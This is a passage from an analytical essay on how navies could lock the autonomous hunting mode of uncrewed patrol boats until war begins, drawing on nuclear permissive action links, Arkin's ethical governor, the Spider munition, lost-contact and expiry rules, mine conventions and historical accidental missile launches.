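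Orders, menu settings and passwords all depend on the people at the console. A navy can issue an order in an afternoon, and a disciplined crew will follow it, but the order cannot stop the hunting mode from starting if an operator presses the wrong button. A menu setting puts the restriction into the software, but an operator who wants the mode can change the setting back. A password keeps out only people who do not know it, and in a busy control room most of the crew may soon know it because each shift passes it on to the next.

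A signed authorization moves the check from the console to the boat. The key holder keeps a secret number, the signing key, and every boat carries a matching public key. When the key holder approves a message such as "boats 14 to 20 may use the hunting mode in this area until midnight", a computer uses the signing key to attach a signature. The boat uses the public key to confirm that the message came from the key holder and that nobody has changed it. The public key cannot make signatures, so a rival who captures one boat does not gain the means to unlock the others.

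The signature will be valid even if the key holder is mistaken, for example if a minister believes a false report of an attack. If the signature check runs on the same computer as the hunting mode, a programming error could start the mode without requiring a signature.

A separate circuit deals with that second weakness. It sits between the boat's computer and its missile launcher, and powers the launcher only after receiving a separate authorization. Because the circuit does not steer the boat or recognize ships, engineers can keep it simple enough to test very thoroughly.

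This works best for a weapon that should never fire in peacetime. The patrol boat is allowed to fire if an operator approves, so a circuit that kept the launcher unpowered until war began would also block legitimate self-defence. The operator's approval could instead go directly to the circuit, which would power the launcher for a single shot. But the circuit doesn't receive any information about which ship the missile will attack, so a faulty program could still fire at a ship the operator had not chosen during the few seconds the power is on.

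Most of the autonomous software has to be on board in peacetime, because the boat has to recognize and track ships then too. Leaving the rest off the boat until war begins may withhold little more than the instruction that lets the program go ahead without waiting for approval. The navy would also have to send the missing part to boats at sea on the first day of a war, possibly through heavy jamming. It could reduce this difficulty by storing the software on board in encrypted form and transmitting only a short decryption key.

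A navy can combine these designs, and probably should for the hunting mode. A signed authorization guards against false orders, and a separate circuit guards against a main computer that fails to follow the rules.

### The password on the Super aEgis II

The Super aEgis II, a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DoDAAM, can detect people and fire at them autonomously at up to three kilometres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?*. South Korea's military has reportedly tested such guns in the demilitarized zone along the border with North Korea.

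Simon Parkin reported for the BBC in 2015 that DoDAAM's original products could all fire automatically. One of the company's engineers told him that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. The company added a password, which an operator must enter to unlock the gun's ability to fire. The operator must then give a separate manual command before the gun shoots.

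The manual command does more than the password to keep a person in charge, because it is required every time the gun fires. A guard who expected trouble could enter the password at the start of a shift and leave the gun unlocked until morning. Behind these safeguards, the gun may still be able to fire autonomously, since the feature list in Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* includes both manual and autonomous firing "with safety".

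The customers' request is modest evidence that buyers will accept a slower weapon to avoid mistakes. They were buying guns to guard places such as airbases, where an apparent intruder may be a lost maintenance worker. But no customer seems to have planned to drop the safeguards when a war began, so the gun is an example of a lock with no set condition for releasing it.

### Permissive action links

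Nuclear weapons have had much stronger locks since the 1960s. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed his government to fitting these locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons held by NATO forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued in an accompanying memorandum that the devices would deter troops from using the weapons without authority "during periods of high tension or military combat". A peacetime lock on autonomous modes is also meant for periods of high tension.

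A permissive action link interrupts a circuit that a nuclear weapon needs to arm, and completes it only after someone enters the correct code. The order to use the weapon comes in a separate message, which crews check against different codes. The weapon can therefore be unlocked but unused, like a patrol boat in the authorized state.

The earliest devices were combination locks with three digits. A later model had four, so that two people could each know half the code. The electronic versions that followed accept six or twelve digits, and some let a commander unlock a chosen group of weapons with one transmission.

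According to Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), designers worried less about someone guessing the code than about someone bypassing the lock. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and set out to make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this would work. In the more advanced versions of the lock, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the device disables the weapon until the factory reassembles it.

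The armed services did not want the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they considered readiness more important. Officials had first called the devices "prescribed action links" and changed "prescribed" to "permissive" partly because it sounded less restrictive. The services changed their minds when they saw that locks would give them more freedom. In a crisis, they could move locked weapons out of storage, where an enemy might destroy them all at once, without the government losing control of them. Similarly, a navy might accept locks on its patrol boats if ministers would not otherwise let armed boats near a rival's coast.

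Installation was slow even after the president's decision. When Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region had no permissive action links, according to Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary. Stein and Feaver report that in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

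The US Navy mostly avoided the devices at sea. It argued that nobody was likely to capture a weapon from a warship and that a submarine might not be able to receive a code. Launching a submarine's missiles instead required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. An uncrewed boat may also be unable to receive a code, but it has no crew to refuse to fire, and a rival can tow it away.

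Strong locks also need honest management. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman nuclear missile, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros and left them there until 1977. By his account, the command cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorized launch, and the launch checklist told crews to make sure the dials still read zero.

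Parts of this story are in dispute. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of these locks, objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused permissive action links with "use control systems". Permissive action links stop a warhead from arming, while use control systems stop a crew from launching the missile. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. This does not quite settle the matter, since no crew has ever had to enable one for a real attack.

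If Blair was right, the organization that had to launch the missiles reduced an expensive lock to a formality, and the political leaders who had asked for it did not find out. The same could happen to the locks on the boats if the fleet set its own codes, so somebody outside the fleet should issue the codes and check from time to time that they are in use.

Even a well-managed permissive action link is useful mainly before a war. According to War on the Rocks, the devices are intended to keep weapons safe in storage and transit, and the danger of unauthorized launches grows after a first limited strike. A peacetime lock is also designed for the period before hostilities. Once the key holder opens it, only the rules of engagement and the commander's restrictions keep the boats from attacking the wrong ships.

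### Failing into a harmless state

Train air brakes are a good model for a lock that has to cope with broken parts. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. The boat's firing circuit can work the same way if it needs a continuous valid signal to stay connected. A flat battery, a cut wire or a crashed program would then leave the launcher without power.

Nuclear designers apply this principle with two kinds of component. A "strong link" is a switch that keeps electricity away from the detonation system until it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link can fail. Modern American warheads have two strong links, one that responds to the operator's input and one that responds to the motion of a real flight. If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance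 of defeating each strong link, and the two fail independently, it has a one-in-a-million chance of defeating both.

The patrol boat could have a similar pair of switches, one controlled by the authorization and one that stays off unless the boat is inside the authorized area. The second switch would be less reliable than a warhead's, because jamming can make the boat's position uncertain, whereas few accidents reproduce the conditions of missile flight.

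Designers of a conventional weapon also have to decide which state counts as harmless. If a hunting mode fails locked, the navy cannot make some attacks it wanted to make, which is tolerable in peacetime, but if a missile defence fails locked, the navy may lose a ship. The two modes therefore need separate locks, so that a fault in one lock does not also lock or unlock the other mode. The lock must cut power only to the launcher, because a boat that lost its steering and lights would endanger other ships in the strait.

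### Arkin's three conditions for firing

A navy could also build the lock into the software's rules for whether to fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a design of this kind in 2007. The US Army had given him $300,000 over three years to survey opinion about lethal robots, design a control system and test it, according to Communications of the ACM.

Most restrictions on weapons are prohibitions, and whatever they do not forbid is allowed. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, consider this inadequate for a robot. They require an explicit instruction to attack targets of the kind it has found, which they call an obligation. For a target *x*, the condition is:

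Fire at *x* only if R and [O₁(*x*) or O₂(*x*) or …] and not [F₁(*x*) or F₂(*x*) or …]

R means that a named person has accepted responsibility for the mission. Each O is an active obligation, and each F is a prohibition, such as a ban on attacks near a hospital. The robot must also be sufficiently certain of what the target is and then look for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to bystanders.

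Suppose the patrol boat uses this system and meets a foreign destroyer.

| Situation | Responsibility accepted | An obligation applies | A prohibition applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime patrol | No | No | No | Hold fire |
| War begins, and the key holder activates an order to attack destroyers of this class | No | Yes | No | Hold fire |
| An officer accepts responsibility, but a hospital ship is close to the destroyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hold fire |
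| The hospital ship moves away | Yes | Yes | No | Fire |

The first row contains a peacetime lock. Every rule in Arkin's design has a marker that records whether it is active, and a navy could keep all obligations to attack ships inactive until the trigger occurred. The first row's condition would then fail for every ship at sea, even if the boat mistook a ferry for a destroyer, so this lock does not depend on good target recognition.

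Arkin's design requires two people to consent before anyone can change the permanent rules, which encode the law of war. It does not require this for the temporary rules of each mission, which include the obligations. A navy that used his system as a peacetime lock would need to protect the mission rules more strictly than the permanent ones, or at least as strictly.

The system requires the operator to accept responsibility before a mission. He confirms when he was trained, reads expert opinions on similar past missions, and ticks a box for each obligation after reading an explanation of it. This is reasonable for one robot and one planned mission, but an officer unlocking 200 boats on the first night of a war would be under pressure to tick the boxes without reading the explanations.

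The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that it would be unjust to blame a commander for a war crime that an autonomous weapon commits. Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem is solvable if responsibility is explicit at every step. Their reply works best for the kind of machine they had in mind, which kept opaque forms of machine learning out of its ethical rules and barred learned changes during a mission, so that an operator could inspect what he was accepting. An operator can read the boat's obligation to attack a certain class of destroyer, but he cannot inspect in the same way how its modern image-recognition program identifies a shape on the horizon as one.

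Overrides could also weaken the lock. Arkin and colleagues think a robot should never set aside the law of war by itself, but they would consider letting a human commander override a restriction in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", once the commander has been warned and has accepted responsibility. In a crisis, many commanders would believe they faced such a catastrophe. If the officer controlling the boats could override the missing obligation, the lock would offer little more protection than a password.

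Arkin's team built a prototype and demonstrated it in simulation. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the system was a "hard sell" to the Army, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use it. The team also had to assume in the simulation that the robot could tell combatants from civilians and accurately estimate its own certainty, which would be the hardest tasks on a real boat.

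### The Spider munition and its "battlefield override"

The US Army built Spider, a ground weapon, as a replacement for the traditional antipersonnel mine. It had an autonomous mode that an operator could switch on, but Congress made the Army remove that mode. One field could contain up to 63 control units with six small grenade launchers each, or 378 launchers in all, and a soldier controlled them by radio from a laptop.

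When someone touched a Spider unit's tripwire, the unit sent the operator an encrypted signal, and the operator decided whether to fire. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* describes a "battle override" that made the unit fire automatically. This turned Spider back into a mine set off by its victims, and campaigners called this kind of feature a battlefield override switch.

According to an Army magazine quoted in The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006), the operator could choose the autonomous mode if enemy forces were known or expected to be present. The magazine did not state who would make that judgment or by what criteria. Scott Stedjan, who coordinated the US campaign to ban landmines, called the weapon "another conventional landmine with a switch".

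The Pentagon's operational testing office described the switch in its annual reports, titled *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*. In the 2005 edition, the operator could direct the munitions to act autonomously or keep control himself. The 2007 edition added "if authorized", which suggests that the Army had started to treat permission as a separate step. By the 2008 edition, the Army had removed the autonomous mode "due to congressional interest" and budget decisions.

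Human Rights Watch had urged Congress to make Spider's funding conditional on this removal. Campaigners cared most about what the weapon could do after someone flipped the switch, so a promise about when a soldier would flip it did not reassure them.

Removing the autonomous mode made Spider less capable. The Army awarded a two-year contract to find ways to compensate for the loss, and the Pentagon lowered the number of enemy casualties that Spider was required to cause to match what an operator could achieve. Without the autonomous mode, the field also depended entirely on its radio link. Tests in 2007 had shown that jamming affected the unit's ability to control the munitions. One concern was interference from the jammers the Army itself used against roadside bombs, but the program manager confirmed in October 2008 that Spider could operate alongside them.

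The Army sent 66 partial Spider systems, without the autonomous mode, to units fighting in Afghanistan in 2009. Leaving the mode out during a war goes further than locking it until hostilities begin. Nearly a decade later the Army was testing an upgraded version, and C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) reports that an operator still controlled it.

The Army does not appear to have restored Spider's autonomous mode since then, although the politics have changed. In December 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on antipersonnel mines and gave regional commanders the authority to use them, according to Common Dreams' *'Devastating': Amnesty Rips Hegseth Memo Reversing Limits on Landmines*. The mode was removed because legislators controlled the funding and cared about the issue, so the Army could ask engineers to put it back if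 legislators stopped caring.

### Why a boat is harder to lock than a warhead

A country has a limited number of nuclear weapons and keeps most of them under guard, but it might have thousands of patrol boats, each cheap enough to lose. Very small risks add up across such a fleet. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a given boat on a given day, a navy with 1,000 boats at sea all year should expect 0.365 accidental unlockings (1,000 × 365 × 0.000001), which means about a 31% chance of at least one. To cut that yearly chance to 1%, the navy would have to reduce the daily risk to about one in 36 million per boat.

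An accidental unlocking can lead to an attack only if a person or a second fault also switches the hunting mode on. But the figures show why a lock that seems excellent on one test boat might not be good enough for a fleet, and why the authorized and active states should depend on different parts of the system.

Because a patrol boat is cheaper than a nuclear weapon, its lock can be more sensitive to tampering. Disabling a nuclear weapon is a serious step, since the factory has to rebuild it. A navy could let a patrol boat erase its hunting software at the first sign of interference and accept that rough seas will occasionally disable a boat nobody has tampered with. It should still set the threshold carefully, because one violent storm could disarm half the fleet.

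Software updates are a more persistent problem. A warhead can keep the same lock for years, but the boats will need new software whenever a rival changes its ships, decoys or jamming. Every update could accidentally weaken the lock, for example by resetting an option or adding a new way to start the hunting mode. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that software changes have not degraded critical safety features. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. During a crisis, they may not have time to both reprogram the weapon and test the changes.

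Engineers could put the lock in a separate component that ordinary updates cannot change. They would modify that component rarely and test it thoroughly each time. The boats should also accept only updates that an authorized organization has signed. That organization then becomes a kind of key holder, because it could sign an update that opens or removes the lock.

The main difference is that a nuclear weapon has no peacetime use that involves detonating it, so its lock can block every detonation until the authorization arrives. The patrol boat uses the same cameras, recognition software, tracking and launcher whether a person approves the target or the boat selects it. In peacetime its lock has to allow the first and prevent the second, and the only difference between them may be where the approval came from. The operator's approval should therefore carry a signature as well. In peacetime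 the launcher would respond only to an approval signed at an operator's console, which the boat could not produce itself.

### Training with and testing a locked mode

The crew has to be good at using the hunting mode on the day the lock opens, after months or years without it. Simulators can teach the procedures, but Spider's history suggests that the procedures may also need improving. In 2007 the Pentagon's testers found that Spider's software, hardware and manuals were too complex. Soldiers at least handled Spider regularly, whereas a navy might discover that its unlocking screen was confusing only when hostilities began.

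Some permissive action links on nuclear weapons accept a training code, which gives the crew a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking the weapon. The boats could accept a training message too, signed with a different key so that it could never open the real lock. Operators would need a clear display of whether an exercise was in progress, since a crew that believed it was training might approve a real target.

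Engineers also have to test that the lock stays closed without a valid authorization and opens when one arrives. If 300 independent attempts to unlock boats all succeed, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. But attempts made in harbour with a good signal are weak evidence of how the lock will work on boats that have spent six weeks in salt water under jamming. Some of the tests should use boats returning from patrol, before anyone has repaired them.

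The hunting mode is the hardest part to test. A navy can try it on a closed range with unarmed missiles, but a range contains few ships and everyone there knows about the test. The navy could also run the mode on ordinary patrols while a separate circuit keeps the launcher without power. The software would record which ships it would have attacked, and officers would later compare this record with the ships' real identities. If the software went through 30,000 independent encounters without choosing a wrong ship, the navy could be about 95% confident that the software makes fewer than one such error in 10,000 encounters.

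Silent testing requires the hunting software to be on board and running in peacetime, which rules out the strongest of the six designs. A navy could install the software only on a few test boats, but then it would have no evidence about how the software behaved on most of its fleet until the war began.

The results would also come from peacetime conditions, unlike those in a war. Ships in peacetime mostly follow shipping lanes and broadcast their names. In a war, warships would hide among merchant vessels, merchant crews would switch off their transponders, and both sides would use decoys. The navy could imitate some of this in exercises with its own ships, but it would have to guess at the rival's tactics. A mode that had chosen correctly during two years of peacetime patrols might still make many mistakes when first used in war.

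## Lost contact, expiry and locking again

A patrol boat needs to carry instructions for what to do if it loses contact with its operators. It can leave its hunting mode as it was, lock it or unlock it. This choice also affects how a war ends, because the order to lock the mode again may not reach the boat.

### Three defaults for a boat out of contact

An enemy who can jam the link can exploit each default differently.

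| Default when contact is lost | Jamming while the mode is locked | Jamming while the mode is active |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last state | Blocks the order to unlock | Leaves the boat hunting, but its owner cannot recall it |
| Lock | Blocks the order to unlock | Switches the hunting mode off |
| Unlock | Starts the hunting mode in peacetime | Leaves the boat hunting, but its owner cannot recall it |

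Locking is the safest default in peacetime but a poor one in war, because a transmitter much cheaper than a warship could switch off the hunting mode across the whole strait.

Unlocking a hunting mode by default when contact is lost is indefensible in peacetime. The default might deter a rival from jamming the link, but only if the rival knew about it and believed that the boats would start hunting. Links also fail by accident, and a militia that wanted a war between the two navies could start one with a jammer.

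Keeping the last state gives a jammer the least influence over an active boat, but the owner cannot later tell the boat to stop if contact is still lost. In every case, the boat must wait before treating silence as lost contact, because links at sea drop out for minutes in ordinary weather.

Contact may also fail halfway through an attack. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, that could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected if the data link failed. The Russian V2U can reportedly choose its own targets without a link. A locked patrol boat could safely be allowed to keep pursuing a target its operator had selected, provided it kept tracking the same ship. If it lost the destroyer behind a ferry and then found a similar warship, it would be selecting a target itself, and it should hold fire.

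### The directive's communications rule

The US Department of Defense's directive on weapon autonomy once had an explicit rule for lost contact. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. Under that rule, a boat restricted to approved attacks could not unlock its autonomous mode by default when it lost contact.

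The 2023 version omits this sentence. The nearest equivalent in that version applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without a link. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version had a similar clause but used "seek" instead of "obtain". The newer wording is stricter because a jammed boat can seek input without obtaining it. But the clause does not forbid a boat from starting new attacks while it is out of contact if they stay within the intended limits.

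Deleting the lost-contact rule changed less in practice than it appears to. Under the 2012 text, senior officials could still approve a weapon that broke the rule. Under the 2023 text, a boat designed to start hunting when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. However, the 2023 text no longer gives engineers a clear default.

A navy would want its missile defence to keep working under jamming, but the newer text makes this difficult. The Department of Defense expects the operator of a supervised weapon to be able to stop an attack even after a failure, and it lists jamming as a possible cause of failure. If the patrol boat keeps shooting at incoming missiles after losing its link, nobody is supervising it, and it may no longer qualify for the exemption for supervised defences. The navy would have to get senior approval for unsupervised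 defence or have the defence shut off when the link is jammed.

### Permission that runs out

A time-limited authorization combines two of the defaults. If the boat loses contact, it keeps its hunting mode until the authorization expires, and then the mode locks. Each renewal is a new signed authorization.

Suppose that 1,000 boats hold 24-hour permissions whose expiry times are spread evenly over the day, and that renewal stops. One twenty-fourth of the permissions expire each hour, so after six hours 250 boats have locked and 750 are still active, and after 24 hours all have locked. If each permission lasts *T* hours, the number of boats still active after *t* hours is 1,000 × (1 − *t*/*T*), until it reaches zero.

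| Length of permission | Active after 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | Total active boat-hours after renewal stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 24 hours | 875 | 750 | 500 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 72 hours | 958 | 917 | 833 | 667 | 36,000 |

The table applies to both a jamming attack and a ceasefire. Six hours of jamming would lock the whole fleet if permissions lasted six hours, but only about a twelfth of it if they lasted 72 hours. After a ceasefire, longer permissions are worse. If an active boat finds and attacks an enemy warship once every 1,000 hours, and no order to stop gets through, the navy should expect three attacks after the ceasefire with six-hour permissions, 12 with 24-hour permissions and 36 with 72-hour permissions. Better target recognition would not prevent these attacks, because the boats would be attacking the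 ships they were designed to attack.

The timing of renewals matters as much as the length of the permissions. If headquarters renewed every 24-hour permission at midnight, an enemy who started jamming at 23:50 would lock the whole fleet ten minutes later, while one who started at 00:10 would have to keep jamming for nearly a day. If headquarters instead renewed each 24-hour permission every hour, every boat would have at least 23 hours left when jamming began, and all 1,000 would still be active after six hours. But the boats would also stay active longer after a ceasefire, for a total of about 23,500 boat-hours instead of 12,000.

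A timer's main advantage over an order is that it needs no radio. Carey, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that an onboard clock and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the vehicle's own movements, can keep working when jamming blocks satellite signals. Inertial navigation drifts, and Carey would not certify a weapon for autonomous use in an area where the uncertainty in its estimated position exceeds what is tolerable there. After a boat has been out of contact for days, its clock would probably be a more trustworthy limit than its estimated position. The clock should not be set by satellite signals, because an enemy who can imitate them could move it forward and lock the boat, and a fault could move it back and prolong the permission.

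The expiry of a permission does not stop a missile that has left the launcher. If a missile needs ten minutes to reach its target, the boat has to stop firing at least ten minutes before the permission ends.

### What mines have had to do

Governments wrote rules for weapons out of contact long before autonomous boats existed. The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which governs contact mines at sea, prohibits unanchored mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control of them. This is an authorization that expires within a set time after contact is lost. The convention also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and requires the same of torpedoes that miss.

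The convention also requires belligerents to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. When they can no longer watch over the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. At the end of the war, each country must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid. If it laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are.

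Mechanisms have not always worked as the first set of duties requires. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, mines drifted across the Black Sea to Turkey and Romania, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. That September, one of the mines damaged a Romanian minesweeper, so it had evidently not become harmless when it broke loose.

The 1996 protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons later set numerical standards for antipersonnel land mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Designers must ensure that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, called self-deactivation, permanently disables the mine when a component such as its battery runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

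Self-destructing mines have appeared to fail more often in combat than the Pentagon claimed. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that American forces had scattered about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have been left. A contractor clearing just one sector of Kuwait reported finding nearly 2,000. Pentagon officials suggested that many of these had never armed properly and so might not have worked as mines either. Even so, a bomb-disposal worker could not tell an unarmed mine from a live one by looking, and a navy searching for a boat that had gone silent would have the same trouble.

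Self-deactivation worked better at Haiphong. American aircraft laid mines with timers in the North Vietnamese port in May 1972, and the peace agreement of January 1973 obliged the United States to clear them. By the time American sweepers arrived, most of the mines had destroyed or disabled themselves, and the sweepers set off only one. The navy then sent an old landing ship, packed with foam to keep it afloat, up the channel several times to show that the way was clear.

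The boats would need both of the mechanisms that the 1996 protocol requires. A software timer could lock the hunting mode. As a crude backup, a part that the mode needs could run on a small battery that cannot be recharged at sea, which would still run down if a software fault stopped the timer. Cold water and age change how long a battery lasts, so its limit would have to be days or weeks longer than the timer's.

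### Relocking for a ceasefire

The order to relock should come from whoever can commit the country to a ceasefire, usually the head of government. But fewer people need to agree to close a lock than to open one. If opening takes two of three key holders, any one of them could have the right to close it, since a mistaken relocking in peacetime does little harm. In wartime it could lose a battle, and an enemy could try to disarm the fleet by forging an announcement of peace, so the boat should check the signature on an order to lock as carefully as on an order to unlock.

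A strict check can also block a genuine order to stop. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing Japan's 1945 surrender as an enemy trick. He kept fighting until March 1974, when his former commander travelled there and relieved him of duty in person. A boat that accepted only one key holder's signature might keep fighting if that person had died or the key had been destroyed in the war. Expiry avoids this because the boat locks without needing a message.

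Negotiators can help by leaving time between signature and ceasefire. In Korea, the two sides signed the armistice at 10:00 on 27 July 1953, and the fighting had to stop at 22:00. Twelve hours would be enough to reach every boat with a working link, but if boats out of contact held staggered 24-hour permissions, half of those permissions would still be active when the ceasefire began. Once a ceasefire looked likely, headquarters could issue renewals that all ended at the proposed hour. If the talks then failed, it would have to renew the whole fleet's permissions at once.

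Submerged weapons are the hardest to stop. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to cease hostilities. Late on 7 May U-2336 torpedoed two merchant ships off the Scottish coast, killing nine men. Its captain had apparently not received the order. The attack had no political effect because Germany had already signed its surrender and could not carry on the war. If it had happened between two navies that still had most of their ships, the victim's government would have had to decide within hours whether the other side had deliberately broken the ceasefire, while its own submarines might still have been within reach of a target.

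The Allies told the submarines to show that they were complying by surfacing, reporting their positions in plain language, flying a black flag and sailing to named ports. Most did, but U-977 stayed at sea for more than three months and surrendered in Argentina in August. Very low frequency radio can reach a submerged boat near the surface, but the boat cannot reply the same way. An underwater version of the patrol boat would have to come up to confirm that it had locked, and its owner might not want to reveal its position in the first hours of a ceasefire.

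Some boats will never confirm that they have locked. Suppose that 12 of 200 do not. An enemy may have sunk them, a storm may have broken their antennas, or they may still be searching for targets. With 24-hour permissions, the owner can expect all of them to be locked a day after their last renewal. If each timer has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, there is about a 1.2% chance that at least one of the 12 is still active after that. Until the permissions expire, the owner could follow the Hague rule and announce the areas where the missing boats might be. That would warn ships away, but it would also show the other navy where the boats had been operating.

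Governments may also have reasons to delay locking their weapons again or confirming that they have. In April 1973 the United States suspended mine clearance at Haiphong for about two months to pressure North Vietnam over ceasefire violations. Similarly, a government could withhold confirmation that its boats were locked. If their permission to operate autonomously was renewable, it could also keep them hunting for targets while it bargained.

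### Whether emergency permissions end

The authorization that Congress passed in October 2002 for war against Iraq had no expiry date. It named Saddam Hussein's government as the threat, and that government fell in April 2003. The Obama administration cited the authorization in 2014 as a further legal basis for fighting the Islamic State, and the Trump administration cited it in January 2020 for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Congress did not repeal it until December 2025. At the same time it repealed the 1991 authorization for expelling Iraq from Kuwait, which American forces and their allies had done within weeks.

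One country's war authorizations cannot establish a general tendency, and Congress has sometimes set a time limit. In October 1983 it authorized American marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months. They left the following February, after a bombing killed 241 American service members, so we don't know whether Congress would have let the authorization lapse. The Iraq case does show how a permission stays in force by default when ending it takes a vote.

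The Pentagon's autonomy directive has the same weakness, because its waiver for urgent military need has no time limit. A legislative provision summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the secretary of defence to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any such waiver and to include its anticipated duration. That would make an old waiver easier to notice, but the waiver would not lapse when the anticipated period ended. The annual review of the directive under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) likewise leaves the existing text in force if the reviewers do nothing.

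An expiring permission makes locking the default, but a navy can defeat this by renewing permissions out of habit. Headquarters would soon automate the renewal of 1,000 permissions a day, and the software would keep renewing them after the original reason had gone. It would be better to let a computer renew each boat's permission daily, but only until a date that the key holder had set, perhaps two weeks ahead. To extend the permissions past that date, the key holder would have to sign a new order naming the enemy and the attack or threat that still justified them.

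## Weapons that fired by mistake and defences left switched off

No navy seems to have published a record of keeping autonomous modes locked until a war began, so nobody can count how often such a lock fails. The closest evidence comes from older missiles. In three peacetime accidents, crews launched a missile despite safeguards meant to prevent it. In a fourth case, an aircraft attacked a warship whose defences were not ready.

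### Three accidental launches

Late on 1 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea, officers of the American aircraft carrier Saratoga decided to practise a missile attack on three ships of the opposing team, about three miles away. One was the Turkish destroyer Muavenet. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* reconstructs what followed almost minute by minute.

A supervisor woke the crew of the Sea Sparrow missile launcher, but the officers never made sure that everyone knew it was a drill. A sailor had to set the launcher's switches to "arm" by hand and turn its plugs from "safe" to "operate". At 23:53 the operator of the targeting console asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. He and the launcher crew had learned that this phrase meant preparing to fire for real. The officer in charge did not know that, and gave permission.

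One of the launcher crew asked, "Is this the real thing?" The console operator said yes without checking, and a sailor went to the launcher and opened both safeguards. Shortly after 00:04 the crew fired two missiles, which hit the Muavenet's bridge. Five Turkish sailors died, including the captain, and 13 were seriously injured.

The Navy's court of inquiry blamed poor briefing, inconsistent terms and the lack of a checklist for drills. It did not blame the man who pressed the button, because he was following what he believed were orders. The launcher crew could speak only to the console operator, so they could not ask the officers who knew it was a drill. When Turkish sailors sued, both sides agreed that no equipment had failed, according to *Aketepe v. United States* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 1996). The judge dismissed the case because he thought courts should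 not decide how to train the armed forces.

On the morning of 1 July 2016, hours before an exercise, a Taiwanese petty officer chose the wrong mode while testing the Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missiles on a navy patrol vessel in Zuoying harbour. An anonymous ministry source told Defense News (*Taiwan anti ship missile destroys fishing boat*, 2016) that the petty officer had switched the system from simulation to combat mode and given a missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away. According to the defence ministry's findings, as summarized by Central News Agency (2016), he had also told subordinates to connect four missiles to the firing system and had set two of them to combat mode.

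DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) reports that one missile launched and flew about 75 kilometres. Missiles of this type fly towards a set position and then use their own radar to look for a ship. The target was imaginary, but the missile hit a fishing boat nearby, killing the captain and injuring three of his crew. The warhead did not explode, apparently because the boat was too lightly built to set it off.

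The navy's commander said the petty officer was working without a supervisor, according to *Soldier fires missile without any supervisors present*. The ministry also faulted the ship's commander and its senior weapons officer for not following procedure, Central News Agency reported in *MND denies conspiracy theories regarding Navy missile fiasco* (2016). The navy's chief of staff said unclear instructions had also contributed, Chen reports in *MND explains cause of missile incident*.

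A former commander of the same class of ship claimed that the crew had mishandled the missile's launch key. The ministry replied that the missile has no launch key, according to Liberty Times. If the ministry is right, one man could remove the main technical barriers by having the missiles connected and choosing the wrong mode.

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile crossed the border and crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. The missile was unarmed. It damaged some property but killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. India at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). In August the air force dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022).

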